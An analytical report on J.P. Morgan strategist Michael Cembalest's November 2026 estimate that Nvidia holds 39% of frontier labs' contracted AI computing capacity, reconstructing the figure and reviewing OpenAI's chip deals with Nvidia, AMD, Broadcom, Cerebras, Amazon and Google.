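# J.P. Morgan's November 2026 report on AI labs' chip deals: how OpenAI and Anthropic are spreading their purchases beyond Nvidia

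## AI chips and how AI companies buy computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Their models run on AI chips, and Nvidia is the largest designer of these chips. Both labs are now also placing large orders with other suppliers. In November 2026, Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management put Nvidia's share of the computing capacity that frontier labs have contracted to buy at 39%, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report compares this with Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. How much can be concluded from these percentages depends on what the labs are ordering, from whom, and how firm the orders are.

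### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers. Training builds the model by adjusting those numbers, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in large grids called matrices. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time, whereas an AI chip, or accelerator, does a great many of these calculations at once. The chip also needs very fast memory to supply its arithmetic units with data. This high-bandwidth memory is its most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware. A frontier AI project links tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

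Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for computer graphics. Customers can program GPUs for many different tasks, and any company may buy them. A custom chip is designed for one company's needs, giving up some flexibility in the hope of a cheaper or more efficient machine. The main examples are Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Large cloud companies pursue custom chips to tune performance, power use and cost to particular workloads and to depend less on the supply of GPUs, according to *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU* (李, 2026), an account of a separate J.P. Morgan report on the chip industry. Switching from Nvidia's GPUs may also require software changes, because developers first wrote much AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

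The two types of chip differ commercially as much as technically. TPUs and GPUs do the same kind of arithmetic, and Google now supplies TPUs to outside customers as well.

### Five suppliers and one manufacturer

Nvidia designs GPUs and sells them to cloud companies, server makers and other buyers, either as chips or as complete racks with networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for roughly half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. AMD also designs and sells GPUs, on a smaller scale. Its Instinct GPUs made up about a fifth of the AI computing capacity that Meta owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

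Google designs the architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, which turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can produce, and places the manufacturing orders. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earns a gross margin of around 60% on these sales. Google uses TPUs for its own products and rents them to cloud customers, including Anthropic.

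Unlike Nvidia, Broadcom earns its money from AI processors by helping other companies design and deliver their own chips. J.P. Morgan's chip analysts put its share of the custom AI chip market at 80 to 85%, according to 李, and its agreement to supply Google with TPUs runs from 2026 to 2031. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* noted that Broadcom also produces custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. A count of deals by supplier could reasonably list the same TPU under either Google or Broadcom.

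Amazon designs its Trainium chips through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it acquired, with help from Marvell and Alchip. It installs the chips in its own data centres and rents out the capacity. Amazon reported in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, and Epoch AI describes Anthropic as by far the largest outside customer for them.

None of these five companies fabricates its own AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's supply, including the chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most complex machine used in production. The main exception is Huawei in China, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its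 access to TSMC. A lab that moves an order from Nvidia to Google or Amazon changes the chips' designer and probably their price, but TSMC still makes them. The move gives the lab more bargaining power over Nvidia but little protection against a stoppage in Taiwan or a shortage of memory. TSMC's investments in Arizona, Japan and Germany may offer more protection than any change of supplier.

### Routes to computing power

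OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Epoch AI finds that cloud partners own virtually all of it. The biggest suppliers are the hyperscalers, meaning the largest cloud companies. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon and Google both rent Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic alongside chips they designed themselves, so a large contract with Amazon may or may not take business away from Nvidia.

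A lab can also rent from a neocloud, a newer and smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. As with a hyperscaler, the neocloud is the chip designer's customer, and the lab is the neocloud's customer. In its annual filing for the year to January 2026, Nvidia attributed a meaningful amount of its revenue to one AI company that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks the company is very likely OpenAI.

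Buying chips outright gives a lab more control, but the lab must find a building, electricity and a lot of money up front. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts it among the outside buyers of TPUs in 2026.

The most ambitious route is to commission a chip. The lab specifies what the chip should do, and a partner such as Broadcom develops it into a finished product. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping the first chips commissioned by OpenAI by September 2026. The lab bears the risk that the chip performs worse than expected, and it still needs a data centre to house the chips.

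### From letter of intent to working chips

News reports use "deal" for agreements at very different stages. The earliest is often a letter of intent, in which the parties state the terms they plan to agree on, usually without an obligation to complete the transaction. A binding contract creates that obligation and may include a minimum-spend commitment, under which the buyer pays an agreed sum whether or not it uses the capacity.

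Broadcom disclosed in an April 2026 filing that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. That access would depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*.

Someone must pay for the equipment before it earns anything, and suppliers sometimes help by providing guarantees. Broadcom has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. According to CRN, Broadcom had reported closing one tranche as of its September 2026 results, worth $35 billion, for a single gigawatt for Anthropic. Still, an August 2026 newsletter, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, cited Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier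 labs' growth.

AI data centers can take years to build, and plans can change along the way. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster much faster, in 122 days. At another Texas site, Goodnight, the developer Crusoe cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

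Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale. Customers may then take up the capacity gradually. Meta's contract with CoreWeave, for instance, is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at most a third of that rate in early 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have far less computing capacity running than they plan to have. OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though a rival's estimate deserves some caution. The combined 3.3 gigawatts is about a sixth of what Broadcom and its financial partners alone hope to support by the end of 2028.

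### Gigawatts and dollars

A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Although it measures power rather than computing, companies use it for chip orders because electricity limits how many chips a site can run and must be arranged years ahead. A contract that runs to 2030 will also cover chips that nobody has finished designing, so a figure in gigawatts is more reliable than a number of chips. Gigawatts also allow a rough comparison between suppliers whose products differ in size.

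Investors and lenders care more about dollars, because they want to know what a lab has promised to pay. But a dollar figure can refer to the cost of building and equipping a site or to the yearly payments for renting one. Stargate Abilene, a site of about one gigawatt, will cost some $32 billion in construction and computing equipment. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, a 2025 forum post, suggested that a TPU contract announced as worth "tens of billions of dollars" for "over a gigawatt" could mean about $12 billion a year over five years for 1.2 gigawatts, or $60 billion in all. Adding that $60 billion to Abilene's $32 billion would produce a meaningless total.

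A figure in gigawatts may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or to the power of the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. At peak load, facility power is about 1.4 times IT power, according to Epoch AI.

The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each rack draws. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia lists as in full production, holds 72 GPUs. Hashrate Index, an industry site, puts its power draw at about 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on the setting. If Epoch AI's figure for an earlier Nvidia generation still holds, shared equipment such as network switches adds about 14%, bringing the total to between 217 and 262 kilowatts per rack. One gigawatt of IT power can therefore run about 3,800 to 4,600 racks, or 275,000 to 330,000 GPUs. If the gigawatt refers to the whole facility, the range is 195,000 to 235,000 GPUs.

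The results are quite different for other chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of power and price for three slightly older chips, which have better data. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit calculations with that of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022.

| Chip | Chips per gigawatt of IT power | Computing power per gigawatt (H100-equivalents) | Cost of the chips alone |
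|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 690,000 | 0.69 million | $15–21 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 480,000 | 1.21 million | $16–20 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,150,000 | 0.75 million | about $4.6 billion |

A gigawatt of GB200s offers about 75% more computing power than a gigawatt of H100s, and 60% more than a gigawatt of Trainium2. These figures come from the chips' specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured with those factors included, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

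In the cost column, the two Nvidia generations are about equal per gigawatt, which fits Epoch AI's observation that the watts bought with each dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat. Gigawatts were therefore a fair guide to chip spending as long as labs bought mostly from Nvidia. Trainium2 costs only about a quarter as much per gigawatt, partly because its figure, around $4,000 a chip, is an estimate of what Amazon pays to obtain it, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. Anthropic pays neither price directly when it rents. Google is in a similar position to Amazon. Its Ironwood TPU is nearly as fast on paper as a GB200, and Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for one, against $33,000 to $42,000 for the Nvidia chip. Nvidia could therefore supply a minority of the gigawatts in a set of contracts and still collect most of the chip spending.

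## What the J.P. Morgan report counted and found

The 39% figure comes from *The Icarus Files: What's next for Nvidia and AI*, which Michael Cembalest published in mid-November 2026. Cembalest is chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, the arm of the bank that invests clients' money. Since 2005 he has also written *Eye on the Market*, a commentary that J.P. Morgan says covers subjects including economics, politics, energy and municipal finance.

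The breakdown behind the 39% is available only second-hand, from a summary by Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency. Eastmoney (东方财富网) carried the summary on the afternoon of 16 November. The agency wrote that the report had come out the day before, which would be Sunday 15 November. However, it was still early Monday morning in New York, so the agency may have been translating an American article from Sunday, in which case the report could have come out on Saturday the 14th.

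By Cembalest's count, Nvidia's GPUs make up 39% of the capacity, followed by Broadcom's custom chips at 24%, Google's TPUs at 16%, AMD's GPUs at 15% and Amazon's Trainium at 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so Cembalest either left out smaller suppliers or counted them under another category. One such supplier is Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. OpenAI signed a 750-megawatt deal with it in January 2026, according to State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026), the source list for a public tracker of AI hardware.

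Cailian Press described the total as computing infrastructure that frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have settled on and will buy. It did not list the contracts, name any other labs, or give a unit or a cut-off date. It mentioned only two deals, which OpenAI announced in October 2025, for 10 gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom and 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. Those two deals are enough to make a reasonable guess at the total.

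### Rebuilding the total in gigawatts

If Broadcom's 24% is only OpenAI's 10-gigawatt order, the total is 10 divided by 0.24, or 41.7 gigawatts. If AMD's 15% is OpenAI's 6-gigawatt order, the total is 6 divided by 0.15, or 40 gigawatts. Rounding can explain the difference. A published 24% could be anything from 23.5% to 24.5%, which allows totals from 40.8 to 42.6 gigawatts, and a published 15% allows totals from 38.7 to 41.4. Only a total between 40.8 and 41.4 gigawatts fits both percentages.

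If the total is 41 gigawatts, Nvidia's part is about 16. The two calculations agree closely, which suggests that Cembalest counted in gigawatts and that these two OpenAI deals account for most or all of the Broadcom and AMD shares. This is still an inference, so it helps to compare it with a count whose inputs are public.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) adds up the OpenAI and Anthropic deals whose size in gigawatts had been disclosed as of 1 October 2026. In the table, the gigawatts in the third column are calculated from the assumed total of 41, and the percentages in the last column are calculated from the index's figures.

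| Supplier | Cembalest's share | Implied gigawatts | State of AI Report's gigawatts | Share of State of AI Report's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 39% | 16.0 | 11.3 | 27% |
| Broadcom custom chips | 24% | 9.8 | 10 | 24% |
| Google TPUs | 16% | 6.6 | 5 | 12% |
| AMD GPUs | 15% | 6.2 | 8 | 19% |
| Amazon Trainium | 6% | 2.5 | 7 | 17% |
| Cerebras | none listed | – | 0.75 | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 41 | 42 | |

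The totals and the Broadcom figures are almost the same. The other rows differ enough to show which choices Cembalest may have made.

The tracker lists 11.3 gigawatts for Nvidia. OpenAI's letter of intent with Nvidia accounts for at least 10 gigawatts. Anthropic can rent up to 1 gigawatt through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and leases 0.3 gigawatts at Colossus 1, the xAI site that now belongs to SpaceX. Cembalest's percentage implies another 4.7 gigawatts for Nvidia.

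Either OpenAI's contract with Oracle or a separate set of its contracts would fill that gap almost exactly, so there is little reason to be confident in either explanation. The Oracle contract is worth $300 billion and covers about 4.5 gigawatts, and Oracle is filling the Abilene site with Nvidia GPUs. The other contracts are for computing worth $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22.4 billion from CoreWeave. The tracker gives no size in gigawatts for any of these, but at the Oracle contract's price of about $67 billion per gigawatt, they would come to 4.7 gigawatts.

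Under either explanation, some capacity might also be counted twice. The GPUs that Oracle installs for OpenAI could be part of the 10 gigawatts in Nvidia's letter of intent, or they could be additional. State of AI Report left PORTS-Pike, an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio, out of its tracker because no source settled whether its capacity overlapped with other deals. Adding the campus would raise Nvidia's share of the tracker's total from 27% to 39%, the same as Cembalest's figure, but Broadcom's share would fall to 20% and no longer match his.

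The TPU row is easier to explain. In May 2026, Anthropic said it had ordered 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. It had announced an expansion of "well over a gigawatt" with Google in October 2025, and the two companies have not made clear whether the 5 gigawatts include it. If they don't, the total would be a little over 6 gigawatts, close to the 6.6 that Cembalest's share implies.

Cembalest's figures for AMD and Amazon look low. AMD's 15% share of 41 gigawatts is about 6 gigawatts, which OpenAI's deal alone accounts for, but Anthropic also agreed on 22 July 2026 to take up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. For Amazon's Trainium chips, the tracker lists about 2 gigawatts for OpenAI and up to 5 for Anthropic, while Cembalest's 6% implies only 2.5 in total. Cembalest's data may stop before late July, or the count may exclude capacity that Anthropic may choose not to take. Adding both of Anthropic's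 deals at their maximum size would raise the total to about 48 gigawatts and lower Nvidia's share to a third.

Another reading of the percentages is barely possible. Broadcom supplies about 3.5 of Anthropic's 5 gigawatts of TPUs, according to State of AI Report. If Cembalest counted those under Broadcom and included both AMD deals, Broadcom would have 13.5 gigawatts, AMD 8 and Nvidia about 21.5, out of a total of about 55. The rounded percentages fit this reading only if the total is almost exactly 55.1 gigawatts, so 41 remains the more likely total.

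### Provisional deals

Nvidia's share depends heavily on OpenAI's letter of intent for 10 gigawatts. Without it, Nvidia would have 6 of the 31 gigawatts in the reconstructed count, or just under 20%. Broadcom would then lead with 32%, and Nvidia would be roughly level with AMD and Google's TPUs.

Cembalest probably did include the letter. Apart from the Ohio campus, the other Nvidia deals mentioned above total 10 to 11 gigawatts, well short of 16, even when the dollar contracts are converted to gigawatts at Oracle's price and all assumed to be for Nvidia chips. So the news agency's description of the capacity as already settled is too strong for the letter, which may be the largest item in the count.

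Broadcom's 10 gigawatts are not much firmer. OpenAI and Broadcom announced them in October 2025 on the basis of a term sheet, an outline of the main terms that normally comes before a full contract. Excluding Nvidia's provisional deal but keeping Broadcom's would be inconsistent. Without either, about 21 gigawatts remain. Nvidia has 6 of them, or 29%, slightly behind Google's TPUs at 31%. Excluding both deals therefore lowers Nvidia's share by about half as much as excluding Nvidia's letter alone.

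Some of the remaining deals are also firmer than others. Most of the sizes in the tracker are maximums that a lab may never reach. Nvidia's letter of intent is instead for "at least" 10 gigawatts, but it isn't binding.

Published shares can also change without any change in what the labs are buying. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the July edition of the same tracker, counted 26 gigawatts for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic, and Nvidia's share of that total was 11 gigawatts, or 34%. By October the total had grown by 10 gigawatts and Nvidia's share had fallen to 27%. Anthropic's deal with AMD was new, but the October total also included older deals that the July edition had not counted: OpenAI's deals for Cerebras and Trainium chips, from January and February, and Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, which began in May. Air Street Press acknowledged in July that it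 was probably understating Anthropic's orders from Nvidia's rivals, because Amazon and Google had disclosed only part of them in gigawatts.

The evidence on timing also favours Nvidia. OpenAI's order with Broadcom runs through 2029, and the first of those chips shipped only in 2026. Anthropic's AMD GPUs will not start to arrive until the first half of 2027. Nvidia's current generation is already going into data centres in large numbers. In July the tracker showed that under 5% of the Grace-Blackwell GPUs in known projects were running, and about 80% had only been announced. By late September SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had 550,000 of them in place, according to a post by Elon Musk that State of AI Report cites. Nvidia's share of what the labs install in 2027 could therefore be well above 39%, even if every order in the count goes through.

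### Where Broadcom's share ends and Google's begins

Cembalest lists Broadcom's custom chips and Google's TPUs separately, although Broadcom is involved in both. This makes sense if the Broadcom category covers only chips that Broadcom develops for customers other than Google. The reconstruction supports this reading, because OpenAI's 10 gigawatts are enough to account for the whole 24%. It also suggests that Cembalest did not count Anthropic's TPUs twice.

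The two categories that include Broadcom's chips together make up 40% of the capacity, one point more than Nvidia. That is an upper limit on Broadcom's share, since it supplies only about 3.5 of the 5 gigawatts in Anthropic's main TPU deal. Adding those 3.5 gigawatts to OpenAI's 10 gives Broadcom roughly a third of the reconstructed total. The same calculation using State of AI Report's tracker gives Broadcom 32%, ahead of Nvidia's 27%. Whether Nvidia is the largest supplier therefore depends partly on how one classifies the TPUs.

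J.P. Morgan's own chip analysts treat TPUs as Broadcom business. According to 许's *博通财报在即，摩根大通坚定看好*, they argued in August 2026 that investors were too worried about Broadcom losing Google as a customer. Under a five-year agreement from April, Google is to increase its TPU orders every year, and Broadcom remains the main production partner for the next four generations of the chip. Google has also brought in Marvell, AMD, Alchip and GUC. The analysts think these companies will assist Google's internal design team and work on additional chips rather than replace Broadcom. They also list Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Alibaba among the other custom-chip customers.

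Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components instead assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium to Amazon, regardless of who helped develop them. This avoids double counting and works well for comparing chip designs, but it is less useful to an investor in Broadcom because it doesn't show Broadcom's sales.

Cailian Press blurred these distinctions further. It attributed the split to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it described as former Nvidia customers that now either develop chips with Broadcom or choose AMD. All three still buy from Nvidia or rent its GPUs. Microsoft, for example, is the customer for 200,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs that the neocloud Nscale has announced. Both deals the agency cited as evidence were OpenAI's, and OpenAI is still Nvidia's largest customer in the count if its letter of intent goes ahead.

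### Comparing 39% with 83%

Cailian Press concluded from the contrast between 83% and 39% that Nvidia's share of the next generation of infrastructure could shrink sharply. But the two percentages measure different things, and Nvidia's share varies widely with the measure. The 83% is in line with other estimates, such as the 85% market share that *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom* (Azhar, 2026) cites from the research firm IDC.

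| What the percentage measures | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Mentions of AI chips in open research papers, projected for 2026 | 91% |
| AI chip revenue from all buyers, 2023–2025 | 83% |
| AI computing capacity in use worldwide, end of 2025 | over 66% |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about half |
| Future capacity in frontier labs' deals | 39% |

The figure for research papers is from Air Street Press, and those for capacity in use and chips sold are from Epoch AI.

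Price differences alone could explain much of the gap between 39% and 83%. If the other suppliers' chips cost as much per gigawatt as Nvidia's, Nvidia's 39% of the gigawatts would also be 39% of the spending. If they cost half as much, Nvidia would receive 56% of the spending. At Amazon's cost for Trainium2, about a quarter of the GB200's price per gigawatt, Nvidia's share would be 71%. That last price is surely too low for AMD, which sells finished GPUs at a profit. The true share is likely somewhere in between, which would be a real decline from 83% but a much smaller one than the headline implies.

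The 83% also covers a wider group of buyers. It includes everyone who bought AI chips, among them cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Even with Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. If the labs in Cembalest's count made a quarter of future purchases and Nvidia kept 83% of the rest, Nvidia's overall share would be 72%, leaving aside the difference in units. The labs' share of the market may grow, since their orders are many times larger than the capacity they have running now.

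The labs also did not start from 83%. Anthropic was already using large numbers of Trainium chips and TPUs before most of the deals in the count, so some of the difference reflects how it has always bought its computing. A proper comparison would be between the labs' future capacity and the capacity they used in, say, 2024, both in gigawatts. Epoch AI's 66% is a better baseline than 83% because it measures computing capacity rather than money, but like the 83%, it covers every buyer.

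The change looks more certain for OpenAI, which has long depended on Nvidia. Of the 28.75 gigawatts that State of AI Report attributes to OpenAI, 18.75 come from Nvidia's rivals. Rivals account for 12 of Anthropic's 13.3 gigawatts. These figures omit contracts stated only in dollars, many of which probably involve Nvidia GPUs, so they overstate the rivals' share. Still, OpenAI's omitted contracts would have to include about 9 gigawatts of Nvidia chips for its Nvidia purchases to equal its purchases from rivals.

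### Cembalest and the bank's chip analysts

*The Icarus Files* is a strategist's commentary for investors, and its 39% is not a J.P. Morgan recommendation on Nvidia's shares. Those recommendations come from the bank's equity research analysts, who follow individual companies. On 12 November, a few days before Cembalest's report, the analysts kept Nvidia at "Overweight", meaning they expected it to do better than the other shares they cover, but cut their price target from $320 to $215. News that chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned appeared the same day, including in *Jensen Huang Resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (Vincent, 2026).

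A positive rating for Nvidia is compatible with a falling market share, because a rating depends on what investors already expect and how fast the whole market grows. Nvidia can sell more chips each year while supplying a smaller part of the total. The same analysts were also recommending Broadcom in August, when their $580 target was 57% above its share price.

In January, Cembalest (2026) asked in *Smothering Heights* whether "the largest moat in market history" was indestructible. A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors, and this one rested on Nvidia's chip designs, TSMC's manufacturing and ASML's lithography machines. The November figures are relevant only to Nvidia's chip designs, because the rival chips also depend on TSMC and ASML.

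The bank's chip analysts also expect a shift away from GPUs, but they forecast shipments to all buyers, whereas Cembalest added up a few labs' deals. In an October 2026 note, they expected custom chips to rise from 32% of AI accelerators shipped in 2025 to 56% in 2027, overtaking GPUs for the first time, according to 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. They forecast total shipments of 26.4 million chips in 2027, including 9.5 million TPUs and about 11.6 million GPUs from Nvidia and AMD together.

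These forecasts make it less likely that Cembalest's 39% is peculiar to two labs, but they can't confirm the number because they count chips, not gigawatts. They also suggest that the shift to custom chips may level off fairly soon. In a September forecast that 李 reported, the custom share rises from 41% in 2026 to 54% in 2027, but only to 55% in 2028.

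## OpenAI's deals, supplier by supplier

OpenAI accounts for about two-thirds of the capacity in the State of AI Report's tracker, so its orders largely determine any estimate of Nvidia's share. Since September 2025 it has announced deals with five chip suppliers, and it reportedly plans to buy from a sixth, Google. The table lists these deals by supplier. It leaves out contracts with cloud companies for Nvidia GPUs or unnamed chips, because they may cover the same capacity as the deals listed.

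| Supplier and date | Chips | Size and value | Legal status | Delivery and latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 22 September 2025 | Vera Rubin, then later GPUs | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | Still no final contract in December 2025; revised in February 2026 |
| Nvidia, 27 February 2026 | Vera Rubin | 5 GW | Announced by OpenAI without contract terms | No delivery dates in the announcement |
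| Nvidia, 17 August 2026 | Future GPUs | 4.25 GW in Ohio, perhaps 3.75 GW more; $150–200 billion per generation of equipment | Agreement to lease the site | First 0.8 GW expected by 2028 |
| AMD, 6 October 2025 | MI450 series, then later GPUs | 6 GW; "tens of billions" of dollars | Definitive agreement | First racks running by 3 November 2026 |
| Broadcom, October 2025 | Jalapeño and its successors | 10 GW | Term sheet | First chips shipped by September 2026; about 1.3 GW expected in 2027 |
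| Cerebras, January 2026 | Cerebras's own chips | 0.75 GW | Signed deal | Among the suppliers OpenAI named in August 2026 |
| Amazon, 27 February 2026 | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | About 2 GW, within a $100 billion contract | Commitment to use the capacity | Contract runs for eight years; Trainium4 arrives from 2027 |
| Google, October 2026 | TPUs | Unknown | Reported plan | OpenAI was hiring an engineer to adapt its models |

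### Nvidia

In the letter of intent, Nvidia (2025) planned to have the first gigawatt running in the second half of 2026 and to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the capacity went into service. The two companies expected to settle the details within weeks. But in December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors they still had no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also warned in a quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, that it might never sign one.

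On 1 February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). Later that month the companies dropped the investment plan and agreed that Nvidia would buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

OpenAI still kept ordering Nvidia's chips. On 27 February, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), it announced 3 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts for training. The total was half the letter's minimum, but OpenAI now specified the chip and its uses.

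The next large order came on 17 August, for the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing the site, and OpenAI will be the tenant. The campus will start with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, all from Nvidia, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the lease and power payments, and it may choose to extend the arrangement to another 3.75 gigawatts.

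OpenAI won't benefit from any of this soon, because the first 800 megawatts are expected in 2028 and the remaining data centers in the first phase should open by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*. The campus also needs new power plants. Plans include 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

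In August, Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, or about 16 with the extra capacity in Ohio. The 12 gigawatts must include the first 4.25 in Ohio, since adding the other 3.75 brings the total to about 16. If they also include the 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity, about 2.75 gigawatts remain. That remainder could be for the older Nvidia GPUs that OpenAI already rents from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies.

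The larger figure may also explain J.P. Morgan's count, in which Nvidia's 39% implies about 16 gigawatts. Nvidia's own estimate is a simpler explanation for that number than the Oracle contract. But if Cembalest used it, he included 3.75 gigawatts that Nvidia had only an option to support and left out Anthropic's Nvidia GPUs.

Nvidia expects roughly $600 billion in sales from these plans. According to a news report carried by Euronext, that sum covers all 16 gigawatts, which works out to about $37.5 billion per gigawatt.

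### AMD and Cerebras

OpenAI's deal with AMD has the clearest legal status of its large chip deals. OpenAI (2025) called it a "definitive agreement" for 6 gigawatts, covering several generations of AMD's GPUs. Installation of the first gigawatt was due to start in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants to acquire AMD shares as OpenAI's purchases grow.

So far AMD has kept to the schedule. In July OpenAI expected to start using Helios, AMD's rack of 72 GPUs, in the fourth quarter and to speed up deployment through 2027, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). OpenAI had its first racks running by 3 November, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026).

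The full 6 gigawatts will take much longer. AMD and its customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, and Helios's other buyers include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. If OpenAI received a third of that capacity every year, it would need about six years to reach 6 gigawatts. AMD would have to increase its output considerably after 2027 to finish the order this decade.

Cerebras's 0.75 gigawatts are a small part of OpenAI's plans. Cerebras's systems are designed for fast responses, and the company is developing a way with AMD to use them alongside AMD's Helios racks for inference.

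### The custom chip with Broadcom

OpenAI calls its first chip Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that the company did the core design itself, using what it knows about how its models move data and carry out calculations. Broadcom turns that design into a physical chip and supplies the networking. TSMC manufactures the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, supplies the circuit boards and racks. OpenAI chose AMD's ordinary processors to manage the machines that hold Jalapeño chips.

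Data center companies then have to install the racks. Microsoft is the main partner named so far, and The Decoder reported that it was likely to buy 40% of the chips.

OpenAI built Jalapeño for inference with large language models. OpenAI (2026) plans to use it for ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and the service that gives other companies access to its models. In June, engineers were already running one of OpenAI's coding models on test chips in the laboratory. But Jalapeño was not designed for training, so OpenAI still needs Nvidia or another supplier for that. OpenAI also has no plans to offer the chip to other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

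OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. That figure leaves out some of the preparation, since *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024, about two years before OpenAI showed the chip in public. OpenAI may develop later versions faster now that it has a team and a working design. By September it was preparing the second generation for tape-out, and its engineers had begun thinking about a third.

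Whether the project is late depends on which promise it is measured against. Early in 2026, Broadcom told investors to expect OpenAI to deploy the chip in volume in 2027, at over 1 gigawatt, according to VectorShift's transcript. By June, Broadcom had delivered some chips and expected production late in the year, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By September it was shipping the first generation, CRN reported. Broadcom has therefore met these targets or come close.

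The public announcement in June was more ambitious, with Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describing "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". By late August OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, with more capacity in 2027. Data centers may have begun to receive the chip in 2026, but it will not provide a gigawatt of working capacity that year.

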